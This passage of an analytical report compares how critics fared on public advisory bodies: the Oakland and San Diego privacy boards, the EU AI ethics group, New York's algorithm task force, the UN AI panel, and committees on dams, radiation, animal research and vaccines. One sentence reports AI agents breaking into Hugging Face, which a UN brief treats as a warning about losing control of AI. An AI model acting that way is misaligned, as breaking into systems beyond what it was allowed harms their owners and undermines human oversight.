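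## How have critics fared on public AI and surveillance bodies?

None of the company bodies described so far seated a campaigner who wanted the company's main products banned. City privacy boards come closer. In Oakland and San Diego, local laws require the police to explain their surveillance technology to a panel of residents, who may advise the city council to end its use. Critics in Oakland used their seats to win bans on whole technologies. San Diego's board has objected twice to the city's licence plate cameras, but the council approved them both times.

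### Oakland's commissioners propose bans

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned surveillance hub. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) recounts how activists, residents and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pushed the council to scale back the project and confine it to the port and airport. The city gave residents a permanent role after that victory.

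The commission can only make recommendations, but the law also binds city staff and the council. Under the draft surveillance ordinance described in a City of Oakland (2017) report, staff would have to write an impact report and a use policy before a department could buy a new surveillance technology, use it or accept a grant for it. The council would then have to find that the benefits outweighed the costs. Technologies already in use would go through a similar review, and individuals could ask a court to enforce the rules. The council passed the ordinance in 2018. City staff must also give the commission a written report every year on each approved technology, according to a police memo in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) papers.

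The commission can also propose rules without waiting for the police to propose a purchase, a power none of the company boards had. Its bylaws, reprinted in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Agenda Packet for the Privacy Advisory Commission meeting* (2025), require it to draft model privacy legislation for the council.

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *May 2 Meeting Packet* (2019) includes a proposal by two commissioners, Brian Hofer and Heather Patterson, to ban the city from using facial recognition. CityLab (2019) credited the commission's work with bringing both Oakland and San Francisco close to becoming the first US cities with such a ban, and Oakland's council adopted one later that year. The commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020) includes Hofer and Patterson's proposals to ban biometric surveillance in general and predictive policing, which uses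 data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Both bans appear in the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), which also clarified when staff must notify the commission about a technology.

These are larger victories than any that critics won on Axon's board, which obtained a promise about face matching that the company could later withdraw. Oakland's council can repeal a ban too, but only by a public vote. The commission may not deserve all the credit. San Francisco was considering a facial recognition ban at the same time, so the idea had support well beyond Oakland. A city can also ban a technology more easily before its police depend on it.

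It is hard to say what share of the commissioners were advocates, because the minutes list them by seat, not by occupation. The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large councilmember and one for the mayor. Hofer, who chaired it in 2020, was a well-known privacy campaigner. Two seats were empty in April 2019, but there is no sign in the minutes that anyone had left in protest.

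The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* turned the law that founded the commission into a template for other cities. But by late 2021, The Oaklandside was reporting doubts about whether the commission worked in practice.

### San Diego keeps its plate cameras

San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board reviews surveillance technology under a similar law, the TRUST Ordinance. The board's longest dispute has been about automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the number plates of passing cars so police can search for them later.

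In 2023 the police proposed putting the readers in streetlights, and the board recommended that the council reject the plan, as OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023) reported. A draft memo for the vote, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, accepted that the police were short-staffed and needed to investigate crimes, but recommended rejection because they had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required. The police said the ordinance stopped them from releasing such documents until the technology had gone through review. If both sides read the law correctly, the board had to review the cameras without the information it needed to judge them.

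The council approved the license plate readers that year by six votes to three, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). By their first review, in late 2025, the concern was partly about who else might see the data. KPBS (2025) reported that California's attorney general had sued the nearby city of El Cajon over its willingness to share plate data with federal law enforcement.

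The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's position hardened as it prepared its advice. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of that advice, advised the council to approve the readers on condition that the police revise their annual report. The board's amended memo of 5 November told the council to stop using the readers until those revisions were complete. It added that both the police and Flock, the company that supplies the readers, were breaking the ordinance.

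All seven members of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board attended the meeting and unanimously approved the amended advice after "significant discussion", according to the board's minutes (2025). The minutes do not record which members, if any, came from advocacy groups, but the board agreed on a position that many campaigners would have supported.

A week later, the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to continue using the technology without any of the 31 changes to policies and products that the board had listed, according to the Times of San Diego. On 9 December the full council considered the policies for 54 police technologies in a single evening. It approved the plate reader policy by a bare majority, with five votes to three and one member absent, according to Figueroa's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025). Dozens of members of the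 public spoke before the vote, according to the Times of San Diego's *City Council Backs SDPD Surveillance Policies Despite Opposition* (2025).

The board still seems to have won some changes. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reported that the police had agreed to "accept or consider" most of the board's recommendations. The police chief, Scott Wahl, said his department had expanded its audits, improved its public reporting and tightened its rules on sharing data, which are the kinds of change the board had asked for. But agreeing to consider a recommendation commits the police to very little, and the lawsuit against El Cajon gave them another reason to be careful about sharing data. The council also agreed to reconsider the system's funding, about $2 million a year, in light of each annual review, so the board will have another chance to make its case.

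The same month, the city acquired Flock Nova, software that combines investigative data from plate readers, emergency calls and other sources. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reported that the city had not told the board, the council or the public because it had decided the software was exempt from review. Tim Blood, a board member, said the board's independent volunteers had no way of knowing what the city was buying, although they had the legal and cybersecurity expertise to help decide what counted as surveillance. The board asked for a larger role in those decisions.

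San Diego's critics had much less influence over Flock Nova than over the cameras. They argued against the cameras in public, before elected officials who had to vote, and although they lost, they won some concessions. City staff had settled the question of Flock Nova before the board knew it had come up.

### Europe's red lines

Critics on the city boards could agree on their own advice, but those on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence were few and had to write ethics guidelines jointly with the industry. The group had 52 members and spent nine months on the guidelines, which the Commission presented in April 2019.

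Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the group. In his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he counted only four ethicists and said that industry had the strongest presence. He had spent months working with a machine-learning expert from the retailer Zalando on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, governments' use of AI to score citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

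By his account, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, first gently asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable" from the text. Then many of the industry representatives, along with members who wanted a more positive vision, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". Three of the prohibitions disappeared, and the others remained in weaker form as "critical concerns".

Metzinger (2019) had already criticized the guidelines in March, before they came out. In slides presented at the European Parliament, he called them "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that they no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. He also gave a philosophical reason for wanting red lines. Guidelines often tell developers to balance one value against another, but he thought there could be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off, which a document without prohibitions does not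 address.

Metzinger had an interest in the prohibitions he had drafted, so his account needs some support from others. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with his remarks about whitewashing. Häggström was hardly neutral, though, since he had helped Metzinger prepare text that did not make it into the final version. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* also drew on interviews with other members of the group, and blamed industry in its headline for defusing the guidelines.

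Yet Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. The accusation of ethics washing was therefore about what the Commission and the industry might do with a fairly good document, as well as what the document had lost.

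The main reply to Metzinger is that the group's work influenced binding law. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, recalls the group's guidelines in its preamble and prohibits a list of practices outright. Such influence had looked unlikely in April 2020, two months after the Commission published a White Paper on AI, when two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

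The Act prohibits only one of Metzinger's three examples in something like the form he wanted. It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, whether by companies or governments. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military systems. For AI that people cannot control, it requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is weaker than a prohibition. The group's industry members had a sentence removed from its guidelines, but legislators returned to the idea five years later. How much credit the group deserves for that is uncertain, because the European Parliament and campaigners outside the group also pressed for prohibitions.

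### New York's missing list of algorithms

New York City set up its Automated Decision Systems Task Force in 2018 to recommend how the city should govern the software it uses to make or support decisions about residents, in areas such as policing and schools. The task force was the first of its kind in the country. Its members included academics and advocates who were openly worried about such software, and they complained mainly that the city would not tell them which systems it had.

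Two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, raised this while the work was still under way. In joint testimony to the City Council, reproduced in a news report on the blog smithforensic (2019), they warned that without real cases the recommendations would be generic ones the group could have produced from existing academic research. After the report came out, Meredith Whittaker, another member and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information and that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". Her complaint is more believable because her colleagues had predicted the result months earlier.

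The city disagreed. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, spokesperson Laura Feyer said that the group had reviewed specific examples from transport, policing, education and emergency management, and that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus" on its main recommendations. Both accounts could be accurate. Officials could have chosen a few examples to show members without giving them a full list of the systems the city uses, and people agree more easily on general recommendations than on whether to keep a particular system. But in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), a city spokesman did not explain why the members had never received such a list.

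Part of the explanation is in Local Law 49, which created the task force and is reprinted in an appendix to its report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The law required members to study the city's systems but did not require disclosures that would compromise public safety or reveal proprietary information. Much of the software that worried the critics came from private vendors or was used by the police, so officials had a legal reason to withhold the most important details from any member, whether or not that member was a critic of AI.

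Critics also worked from outside. In March 2019 a group of organisations and individuals asked the task force to consult the public quickly, in a letter published as the AI Now Institute's *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019). In December, two weeks after the official report, the institute released a "shadow report" with its own account of the process and recommendations. The AI Now Institute (2019) wrote that little was known about what had happened inside the task force and that the public record was insufficient. PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019) noted that the shadow report revealed infighting among the members, although the city had spoken of consensus.

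Like the Electronic Frontier Foundation at Axon, AI Now had someone inside the process while criticising it from outside. In its shadow report, AI Now warned other cities about shortcomings in the official report that the official report itself was unlikely to mention, but it could not supply the missing list either.

### The UN panel and its funders

The United Nations' AI panel has drawn the opposite complaint, that it is too close to the industry's money. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel can't make rules, and its reports can't recommend policies.

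The UN's independent panel on AI includes people who worry about the technology as well as employees of the companies that make it. Its members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who has long criticised Facebook and was a member of the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal scientist at a Microsoft laboratory among the members.

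The founding resolution of the UN's AI panel, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires members to disclose every financial, professional and personal conflict of interest, both at nomination and afterwards, but does not require the disclosures to be published. It invites companies and foundations to help fund the panel, but requires those contributions to be public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its procedures. In the UN's climate panel, such procedures include the conflict-of-interest policy.

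The first objection on these grounds concerned a government. According to the United Nations' summary of the Assembly's debate on the appointments, Ukraine abstained because it believed that Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel's first report, published in July, named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The report did not give the amounts or conditions, or publish any member's declaration of interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" but was a reason for itemised disclosure. They also objected that the report presented a broad consensus, with only a note that no member endorsed every point, when its task was to record scientific disagreements. Readers therefore could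 not tell which arguments, if any, the panel's critics had lost.

In September, Ahmed's investigation extended the complaint to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, under a headline saying that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), the UN says that officials assessed the candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including that some members would step aside from certain work. The UN's *FAQ* adds that members serve in a personal capacity and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings.

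This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody checked. Experts in a small field will have conflicts, and a process that found none would be more worrying. Kahl, who is critical of how the British government has handled Bengio's overlapping roles, cites the panel as an example of good practice. But outsiders have to trust a procedure they cannot inspect. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN could easily adopt the agency's stricter practice. Tucker and colleagues' own article shows how common such ties are. It disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that the site that published the article had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

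It isn't obvious which way the ties would bias the panel. Its first short brief, also in September, examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and treated it as a warning about losing control of AI, which is not good publicity for OpenAI. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argued that this framing still helped the company because it turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical puzzle. Critics who fear the technology and critics who distrust the companies can therefore read the same brief in opposite ways, so appointing the first kind may not satisfy the second.

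### How the five bodies compare

| Body | Effect on decisions | Gridlock | Exits | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland commission | City adopted bans that commissioners proposed | None apparent | Two of nine seats empty in April 2019, reasons unclear | A model for other cities, with local doubts by 2021 |
| San Diego board | Council kept the cameras; police accepted or agreed to consider most changes | None; unanimous in 2025 | All seven members present for the 2025 vote | Council committee disregarded its advice within a week |
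| EU expert group | Red lines dropped from the guidelines; later law banned social scoring | None; finished in nine months | Metzinger criticised the result publicly | A member accused it of ethics washing |
| New York task force | General recommendations, with no list of systems | Infighting, but it produced a report | Members criticised it publicly | Outside critics published a rival report |
| UN panel | Too early to judge | None apparent | None reported | Disputed over funding and undisclosed interests |

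The legitimacy column mostly records the opinions of journalists, campaigners and officials, because none of this evidence comes from a survey of the people affected.

### What caused the delays?

Critics on San Diego's board hardly slowed the city's use of license plate readers, although opponents of seating critics expect them to slow everything down. The council approved the readers 34 days after the board advised against their continued use, and the cameras kept running throughout. The ordinance calls for a review every year, but the first came about two years after the council first approved the readers, a longer delay that suited the police.

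In New York, the main problem was missing information. The members spent 18 months on a report, and several of them thought it never got past the first step of finding out what the city used. More agreeable members would probably have finished sooner, but only by not asking for that information.

Legal process accounts for some of the remaining delay. Oakland's ordinance requires an impact report, a use policy, a review by the commission and a council vote, which take time even if everybody likes the technology. A police report on one crime-data system was dated 12 May 2025 and was in the commission's papers for 6 November. The police may have submitted it late, or the commission may not have had room for it sooner. Commissioners meet for a few hours at a time, and in May 2019 their agenda allowed 20 minutes for the proposed facial recognition ban and an hour for a policy on remote police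 cameras.

The council chose to require the reports, and it would still require them if every commissioner were a retired officer. A police chief might fairly reply that the critics are responsible for the legal process too, since campaigners like them wanted these laws. But critics on the five bodies could not hold up a decision by refusing to agree, because the bodies could only advise. San Diego's officials did not wait for advice on Flock Nova, because they decided for themselves that the ordinance did not apply.

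## What happened when opponents were seated on committees for other technologies?

Declared opponents of AI have rarely sat on AI bodies, but opponents of other technologies have sat on bodies dealing with dams, radiation, animal experiments and vaccines. A commission of dam builders and anti-dam campaigners agreed on a report, but the main funders and dam-building countries declined to adopt it in full. A British radiation committee split, and two of its members published their own report. In the United States, a health secretary who had campaigned against vaccines replaced every member of a vaccine committee, and a court blocked most of his appointees.

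### The World Commission on Dams

By the mid-1990s, protests at dam sites had made large dams costly and embarrassing for the World Bank, which helped fund many of them. *A Watershed in Global Governance* (Dubash, Dupar and colleagues, 2001) describes how the Bank and the World Conservation Union (IUCN) brought builders, officials and opponents together in Gland, Switzerland, in 1997. Participants agreed to set up an independent commission that would assess what large dams had done for development and write guidelines for future ones. AlterNet's *Damming the World Bank* (2005) suggests that the Bank insisted on covering all large dams to draw attention away from its own troubled projects. But according to Dubash and colleagues, everyone at the meeting wanted a review that went beyond the Bank's dams, so the wide remit may have suited both sides.

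The two sides then fought over who would serve. Staff of the Bank and IUCN believed the meeting had authorised them to choose the commissioners, while campaigners expected a say. They agreed on a chair fairly smoothly. Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, had approved a large dam, which reassured the industry, and his record as a human rights and anti-apartheid activist reassured campaigners. But campaigners called the organisers' first list of ten candidates "an insult" because it included no active opponent of dams and nobody who directly represented the communities dams had affected. They threatened to withdraw, the organisers threatened to carry on without them, and Asmal threatened to resign. The organisers eventually let a few representatives of the interest groups join the selection. In Hirschman's terms, the campaigners had used the threat of exit to gain a voice before the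 commission existed.

The twelve commissioners came in equal numbers from groups that AlterNet labels "pro-dam", "mixed" and "anti-dam". Medha Patkar led the protests against dams on India's Narmada River. Göran Lindahl ran the engineering company ABB, then the world's largest supplier of hydropower generators. Before one meeting in 2000, Patkar, weak from a hunger strike against a Narmada dam, showed photographs of the villagers to Lindahl, who had arrived by private jet. Others came from less confrontational advocacy groups. Environmental Defense Fund announced in *World Commission On Dams To Build Consensus Out Of Dam Controversies* that Deborah Moore, one of its senior scientists, would serve. All the commissioners sat in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their employers or movements to anything.

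Asmal ran the commission by "sufficient consensus", a method he knew from the African National Congress. Commissioners first settled the issues they could roughly agree on and left the difficult ones for later. No single member could veto the whole report. Asmal expected each small agreement to make it harder for anyone to withdraw.

The commissioners also put off arguing about the merits of dams until they had gathered evidence together. Over two years they commissioned case studies and a survey of 150 large dams, visited sites and held public hearings in several regions. One commissioner said that finding the facts jointly "allowed us to build trust". Meeting resettled communities reportedly moved an engineer on the commission who had never seen how such people lived. The members from international business and government learned less because they attended fewer of the hearings.

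Nelson Mandela launched the report in London in November 2000. The commissioners concluded that dams had made an important contribution to human development, but that people had too often paid "an unacceptable and often unnecessary price" for it. Large dams tended to finish late and over budget, and many missed their physical and economic targets. The commissioners wanted everyone who bore a project's risks to help negotiate whether and how it went ahead.

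Patkar signed the World Commission on Dams report and added her own comment. She endorsed the process and its results but argued that her colleagues had not addressed deeper faults in how countries pursue development, of which dams were one symptom. The comment let her sign while publicly maintaining her views. Without it, the other commissioners might have had to choose between rewriting the text and losing her signature.

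Luck also helped the commission reach agreement. Jan Veltrop, its best-liked member from the industry, had replaced another former president of the same international dams association, and some commissioners doubted they could have agreed with his predecessor. They also praised Patkar's flexibility, although some people had earlier blamed her for pushing her own interests too hard over a planned consultation in India, which fell through. Shen Guoyi, an official at China's water ministry and a potential dissenter, resigned halfway through, and China did not respond to a request for a replacement. The Chinese government later told the World Bank that it disagreed with most of the commissioners' positions, so agreement would probably have been harder to reach if Shen had stayed.

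Dubash and colleagues are the main source for this account, and they had some ties to the commission. One of their institutions had a representative on its advisory forum, and the commission paid to translate and distribute their findings. But they interviewed people on several sides while the work was going on, and they record plenty of ill will.

### What became of the dams report

The commission could not enforce its recommendations. Bretton Woods Project's *World Commission report has far-reaching implications* (2000) lists what the commission asked of development banks, including reviewing past projects and sharing the cost of putting them right. More than a hundred campaign groups from 39 countries called on the World Bank and other public funders to adopt the recommendations immediately and in full. The Bank accepted the report's broad principles but would not make its detailed guidelines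 conditions for lending. India, one of the world's biggest dam builders, rejected the report.

Supporters and opponents of the commission explain this differently. John Briscoe, a former water adviser at the World Bank, thought the commissioners had gone too far, as the title of his paper *Overreach and Response* (2010) indicates. He saw a "moral hazard" in most discussions of development, because some people make the decisions and others live with the consequences. This is a fair challenge to twelve unelected commissioners, since a poor country that gives up a dam also gives up electricity and irrigation. But it applies equally to governments that flood villages, and the commissioners tried to address the same problem by proposing negotiations with the people who bear the risks.

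Ten years on, the dam campaigner Peter Bosshard took the opposite view. In *The right course for rivers*, he maintained that the recommendations were still right and pointed out that dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. FutureDAMS's *The World Commission on Dams Then and Now* marked the twentieth anniversary with participants' recollections. It accepts that putting supporters and opponents on one commission had seemed risky at best, but concludes that the commission fulfilled its mandate.

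Dubash and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that the commissioners worked much harder at agreeing with one another than at persuading the 68 members of their advisory forum, who included the funders, companies and governments that would have to act. Two years of hearings and site visits had changed how the commissioners saw the problem, but officials in Delhi or Washington who read the report had not shared that experience. OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023, when they reached a decision in private and left the people they depended on to understand it afterward.

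The commission's makeup may still have led people to take its report more seriously. Dubash and colleagues thought the report carried moral authority because people from such different backgrounds had signed it. They also credited the commissioners from affected and indigenous communities with getting villagers' evidence considered alongside the engineering studies. A panel of moderate experts could have heard from villagers too, but it would have had less reason to think of doing so.

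### Britain's divided radiation committee

Britain's Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) considered a narrower, scientific question. Internal emitters are radioactive substances that irradiate the body from inside after people breathe them in or swallow them. Official risk estimates relied heavily on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whom the explosions had mostly irradiated from outside. Critics argued that the estimates therefore missed much of the damage that small amounts of radioactive material could do inside the body.

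Britain's environment minister set up CERRIE in 2001. According to Nuclear Monitor (2004), a newsletter that campaigns against nuclear power, its members represented the nuclear industry, the radioactive recycling industry and nuclear critics. COMARE, the government's standing advisory committee on radiation and health, later explained that the government included people with "extremely polarised positions" because CERRIE was meant to collect the widest range of views. Official guidelines required the chairs of scientific committees to take account of views, including extreme ones, that their own members might not hold.

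The body was first titled a "consultative exercise" and only later became a committee. A consultation succeeds if everyone has explained what they think, but people expect a committee to reach a conclusion. The members had been picked for a consultation and then had to reach a conclusion together.

They found it hard to agree in many areas, though COMARE noted that a clear majority view usually emerged. The majority thought that the existing approach to risk was not substantially wrong, but that scientists had paid too little attention to its uncertainties. According to a summary of the findings in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the risk might be ten times the earlier estimate in some cases and almost zero in others.

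Two members, Chris Busby and Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign, could not accept this. The committee argued about the science and about how to publish their dissent, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the drafting of the final report "almost descended to a fist fight". In 2004 the committee published the majority's report, and the dissenters published a separate minority report. Its claims went well beyond radiation biology. One was that the "nuclear project cannot function without freedom to dump and pollute".

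The majority's report suggests that including the two critics was worthwhile. Its finding of a tenfold uncertainty is uncomfortable for an industry that depends on public confidence in its safety limits, and Nuclear Monitor described both reports as critical of the assumptions behind international radiation standards. The majority might have reached the same finding without Busby and Bramhall, since other members also doubted the official models. Still, someone who must answer a hostile colleague's objections at every meeting has more reason to work out how uncertain an estimate is.

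The split also made the advice harder to use. Ministers received a majority view, a rival report from people they had invited, and then separate advice from COMARE, which reviewed CERRIE's work. A government that wanted to keep its safety limits unchanged could choose the document that suited it, and so could campaigners. Because CERRIE's dissenters rejected the common text, readers had to decide whom to believe. Patkar's comment had done much less damage to the dams report, because she endorsed its common text and published her objections after it.

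### Reserved seats in animal research

Animal ethics committees review proposed experiments on animals, and some countries guarantee places on them to people from outside science. In Sweden, a judge chairs each regional committee. Researchers and animal-care staff fill half of the other seats, and laypeople, some from animal welfare organisations, fill the rest. In Australia, institutions appoint their own committees under a national code that state laws make binding. Each committee must include an independent layperson and someone with an established commitment to animal welfare who has no connection with the institution. These two categories must make up at least a third of the members.

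An experiment cannot start without these committees' approval, a power that the dams commission and CERRIE lacked. But animal welfare members cannot refuse an experiment by themselves. Australian committees try to reach consensus, and may decide by majority only after members have had time to reconsider the proposal and discuss it again. A welfare member who is losing the argument can therefore delay approval and use that time to ask for changes, such as better pain relief or fewer animals.

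Most of these members are probably not sharp critics. A person who thinks all animal experiments are wrong would have to spend years helping to approve them, so the seats tend to attract people who want experiments to be less cruel. Members of Meta's Oversight Board are in a similar position, because they must accept the company's policies in order to apply them. Reserved seats ensure that someone argues for the animals, whoever runs the laboratory, but they do not guarantee that those arguments will often succeed.

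### The vaccine committee that Kennedy replaced

In the other cases, critics served alongside people who disagreed with them, but on the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), critics took most of the seats. The committee recommends how Americans should use vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) makes the final decision, but the recommendations have legal effects. For example, insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends at no cost to the patient.

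Health secretaries have long had the power to appoint members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel. They usually appointed them in rotation, from candidates nominated by medical and scientific organisations and vetted by officials, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist who became health secretary in February 2025, dismissed all 17 members on 9 June and named the first replacements two days later. He said he was putting public trust "above any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda".

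Kennedy's appointees included Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management who had called for an end to the use of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, and Robert Malone, an early mRNA researcher who had become a prominent critic of those vaccines. They also included doctors and scientists who were not campaigners and had long careers in fields such as heart disease, transplants and emergency medicine. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that prepared the committee's decisions, calling their organisations special interests.

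The new committee took three votes that later ended up in court, and the CDC put all of them into effect:

- In June 2025 it recommended that makers of flu vaccines stop using thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, to individual decisions when the mother had tested negative for the virus.

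The three votes against the hepatitis B change show that Kennedy's appointees did not all think alike. The committee also did not control all vaccine policy. In May 2025, before he dismissed the old members, Kennedy bypassed them and ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. They were likely to object. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the new members, even though they were likely to agree.

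The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025. Kennedy replied on social media that doctors who departed from the CDC's official list would not have the protection that federal law gives for vaccine injuries. Parents therefore had conflicting advice from the government and the main professional body for children's doctors. The academy and other medical groups had already sued Kennedy over his May order, and in November they added a challenge to the new committee.

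### Why a court blocked the appointments

On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the appointments of 13 members, the committee's votes and the January cuts. Murphy (2026) found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the new committee probably broke a law requiring federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced. The ruling was preliminary, based on what the medical groups were likely to prove at trial.

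Murphy based his finding on the members' expertise, not their opinions. The committee's charter requires knowledge of vaccines or immunisation, and he found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience of the subject. That count included two recent appointees whose qualifications he assumed without examining. He also thought the selection had been careless. Appointments normally took about two years, with open applications and references, but Kennedy's first replacements had taken less than four months.

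The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, and that a fuller record might show more relevant experience than he had seen. He also acknowledged that a government may balance points of view in many different ways. His reasoning would not prevent a vaccine critic with the right expertise from serving.

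The medical groups welcomed the ruling and slightly overstated it. In their statement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (American College of Physicians, 2026), they said the ruling overturned Kennedy's May 2025 order, but Murphy had declined to grant relief against that order because it was unclear whether the groups could still challenge it in court.

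Blocking 13 members left the committee without the quorum it needed to act. Reuters warned in *COVID Shots, Newer Vaccines in Limbo After Court Dinged Kennedy's Advisory Panel* (2026) that Americans might enter the next respiratory disease season without clear guidance on COVID-19 shots and updated flu vaccines. The government's lawyers argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Kennedy could have named new members, but the government feared that the court would block them too.

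The government appealed only against the order blocking the 13 appointees, not against the suspension of the votes or of the January cuts. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that the chief judge, David Barron, found it "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". His doubt is understandable, because Murphy blocked all 13 even though, by his own count, about four had meaningful experience of vaccines. By the time of the hearing, the committee had cancelled two meetings and expected to cancel a third.

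The committee came to this standstill because its appointments would not stand up in court, not because its members could not agree. They had voted readily enough while they were allowed to. A slower and more open selection process would have reduced the legal risk.

### Minority, balanced and dominant critics

CERRIE's two dissenters could make the majority explain its conclusion and could publish their own, but they could not change the majority's. Animal welfare members are in a similar position but have more leverage, because scientists need the committee's approval and will usually accept some changes to get it. On the dams commission, neither camp had enough seats to write the report alone, so they had to bargain and produced a text that neither would have written. Vaccine critics and their allies on ACIP could outvote anyone who disagreed, and they changed national policy within months.

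Critics with more seats thus had more effect on the advice, but they did not gain wider acceptance for it. Governments ignored a balanced commission, and paediatricians ignored a committee that critics dominated. Both could ignore the advice because they were the ones who would carry it out when building dams or vaccinating children.

The committees also differed in whom the critics opposed, which may matter more than how many seats they held. Kennedy's appointees were critics of vaccines, but they had the support of the minister who chose them, and nobody appointed them to contest his plans. Patkar and the CERRIE dissenters were arguing against the interests of powerful organisations that had helped to set up their committees. ACIP is therefore better evidence of what happens when someone in power appoints people who already agree with him than of what happens when critics get power. An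 AI minister who wanted no restrictions could capture a safety committee in the same way, by filling it with enthusiasts.

Outright gridlock was rare. The dams commission and CERRIE produced reports, and the vaccine committee voted until the court intervened. But the dams commission and CERRIE only had to give advice, and neither needed unanimity to finish. If Patkar or Busby had held a veto over a dam or a nuclear plant, there might have been gridlock.

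### How far the comparison with AI holds

Dams, radiation and vaccines have long records that a committee can study. The dams commissioners could check 150 dams against the promises made for them, and doctors had given hepatitis B vaccines to newborns for decades. With such evidence, people can show that a critic is wrong, and a judge can compare a member's career with a charter that specifies the relevant expertise. Some disputes about AI can also be settled with evidence. For example, a test could show Axon's board whether face recognition made more errors on women and people of colour. Other disputes concern systems that nobody has built yet. Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and about whether engineers, social scientists or the people a system affects are best placed to judge. A company could therefore dismiss a well-founded warning as a fringe opinion,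 or give a seat to a crank, and not discover its mistake for years.

Speed is the other difficulty. The dams commissioners needed two years to learn to work together, and CERRIE ended in disagreement after about three. A large dam takes many years to plan and build, so advice after two years can still affect it, but an AI company may release several models in that time. Even Axon's board needed a year to assess a single drone. Animal ethics committees fit this pace better because they review each experiment before it begins and do not try to settle whether animal research is right. But their speed depends on members accepting that most of the work will go ahead, which the sharpest critics of AI do not accept.

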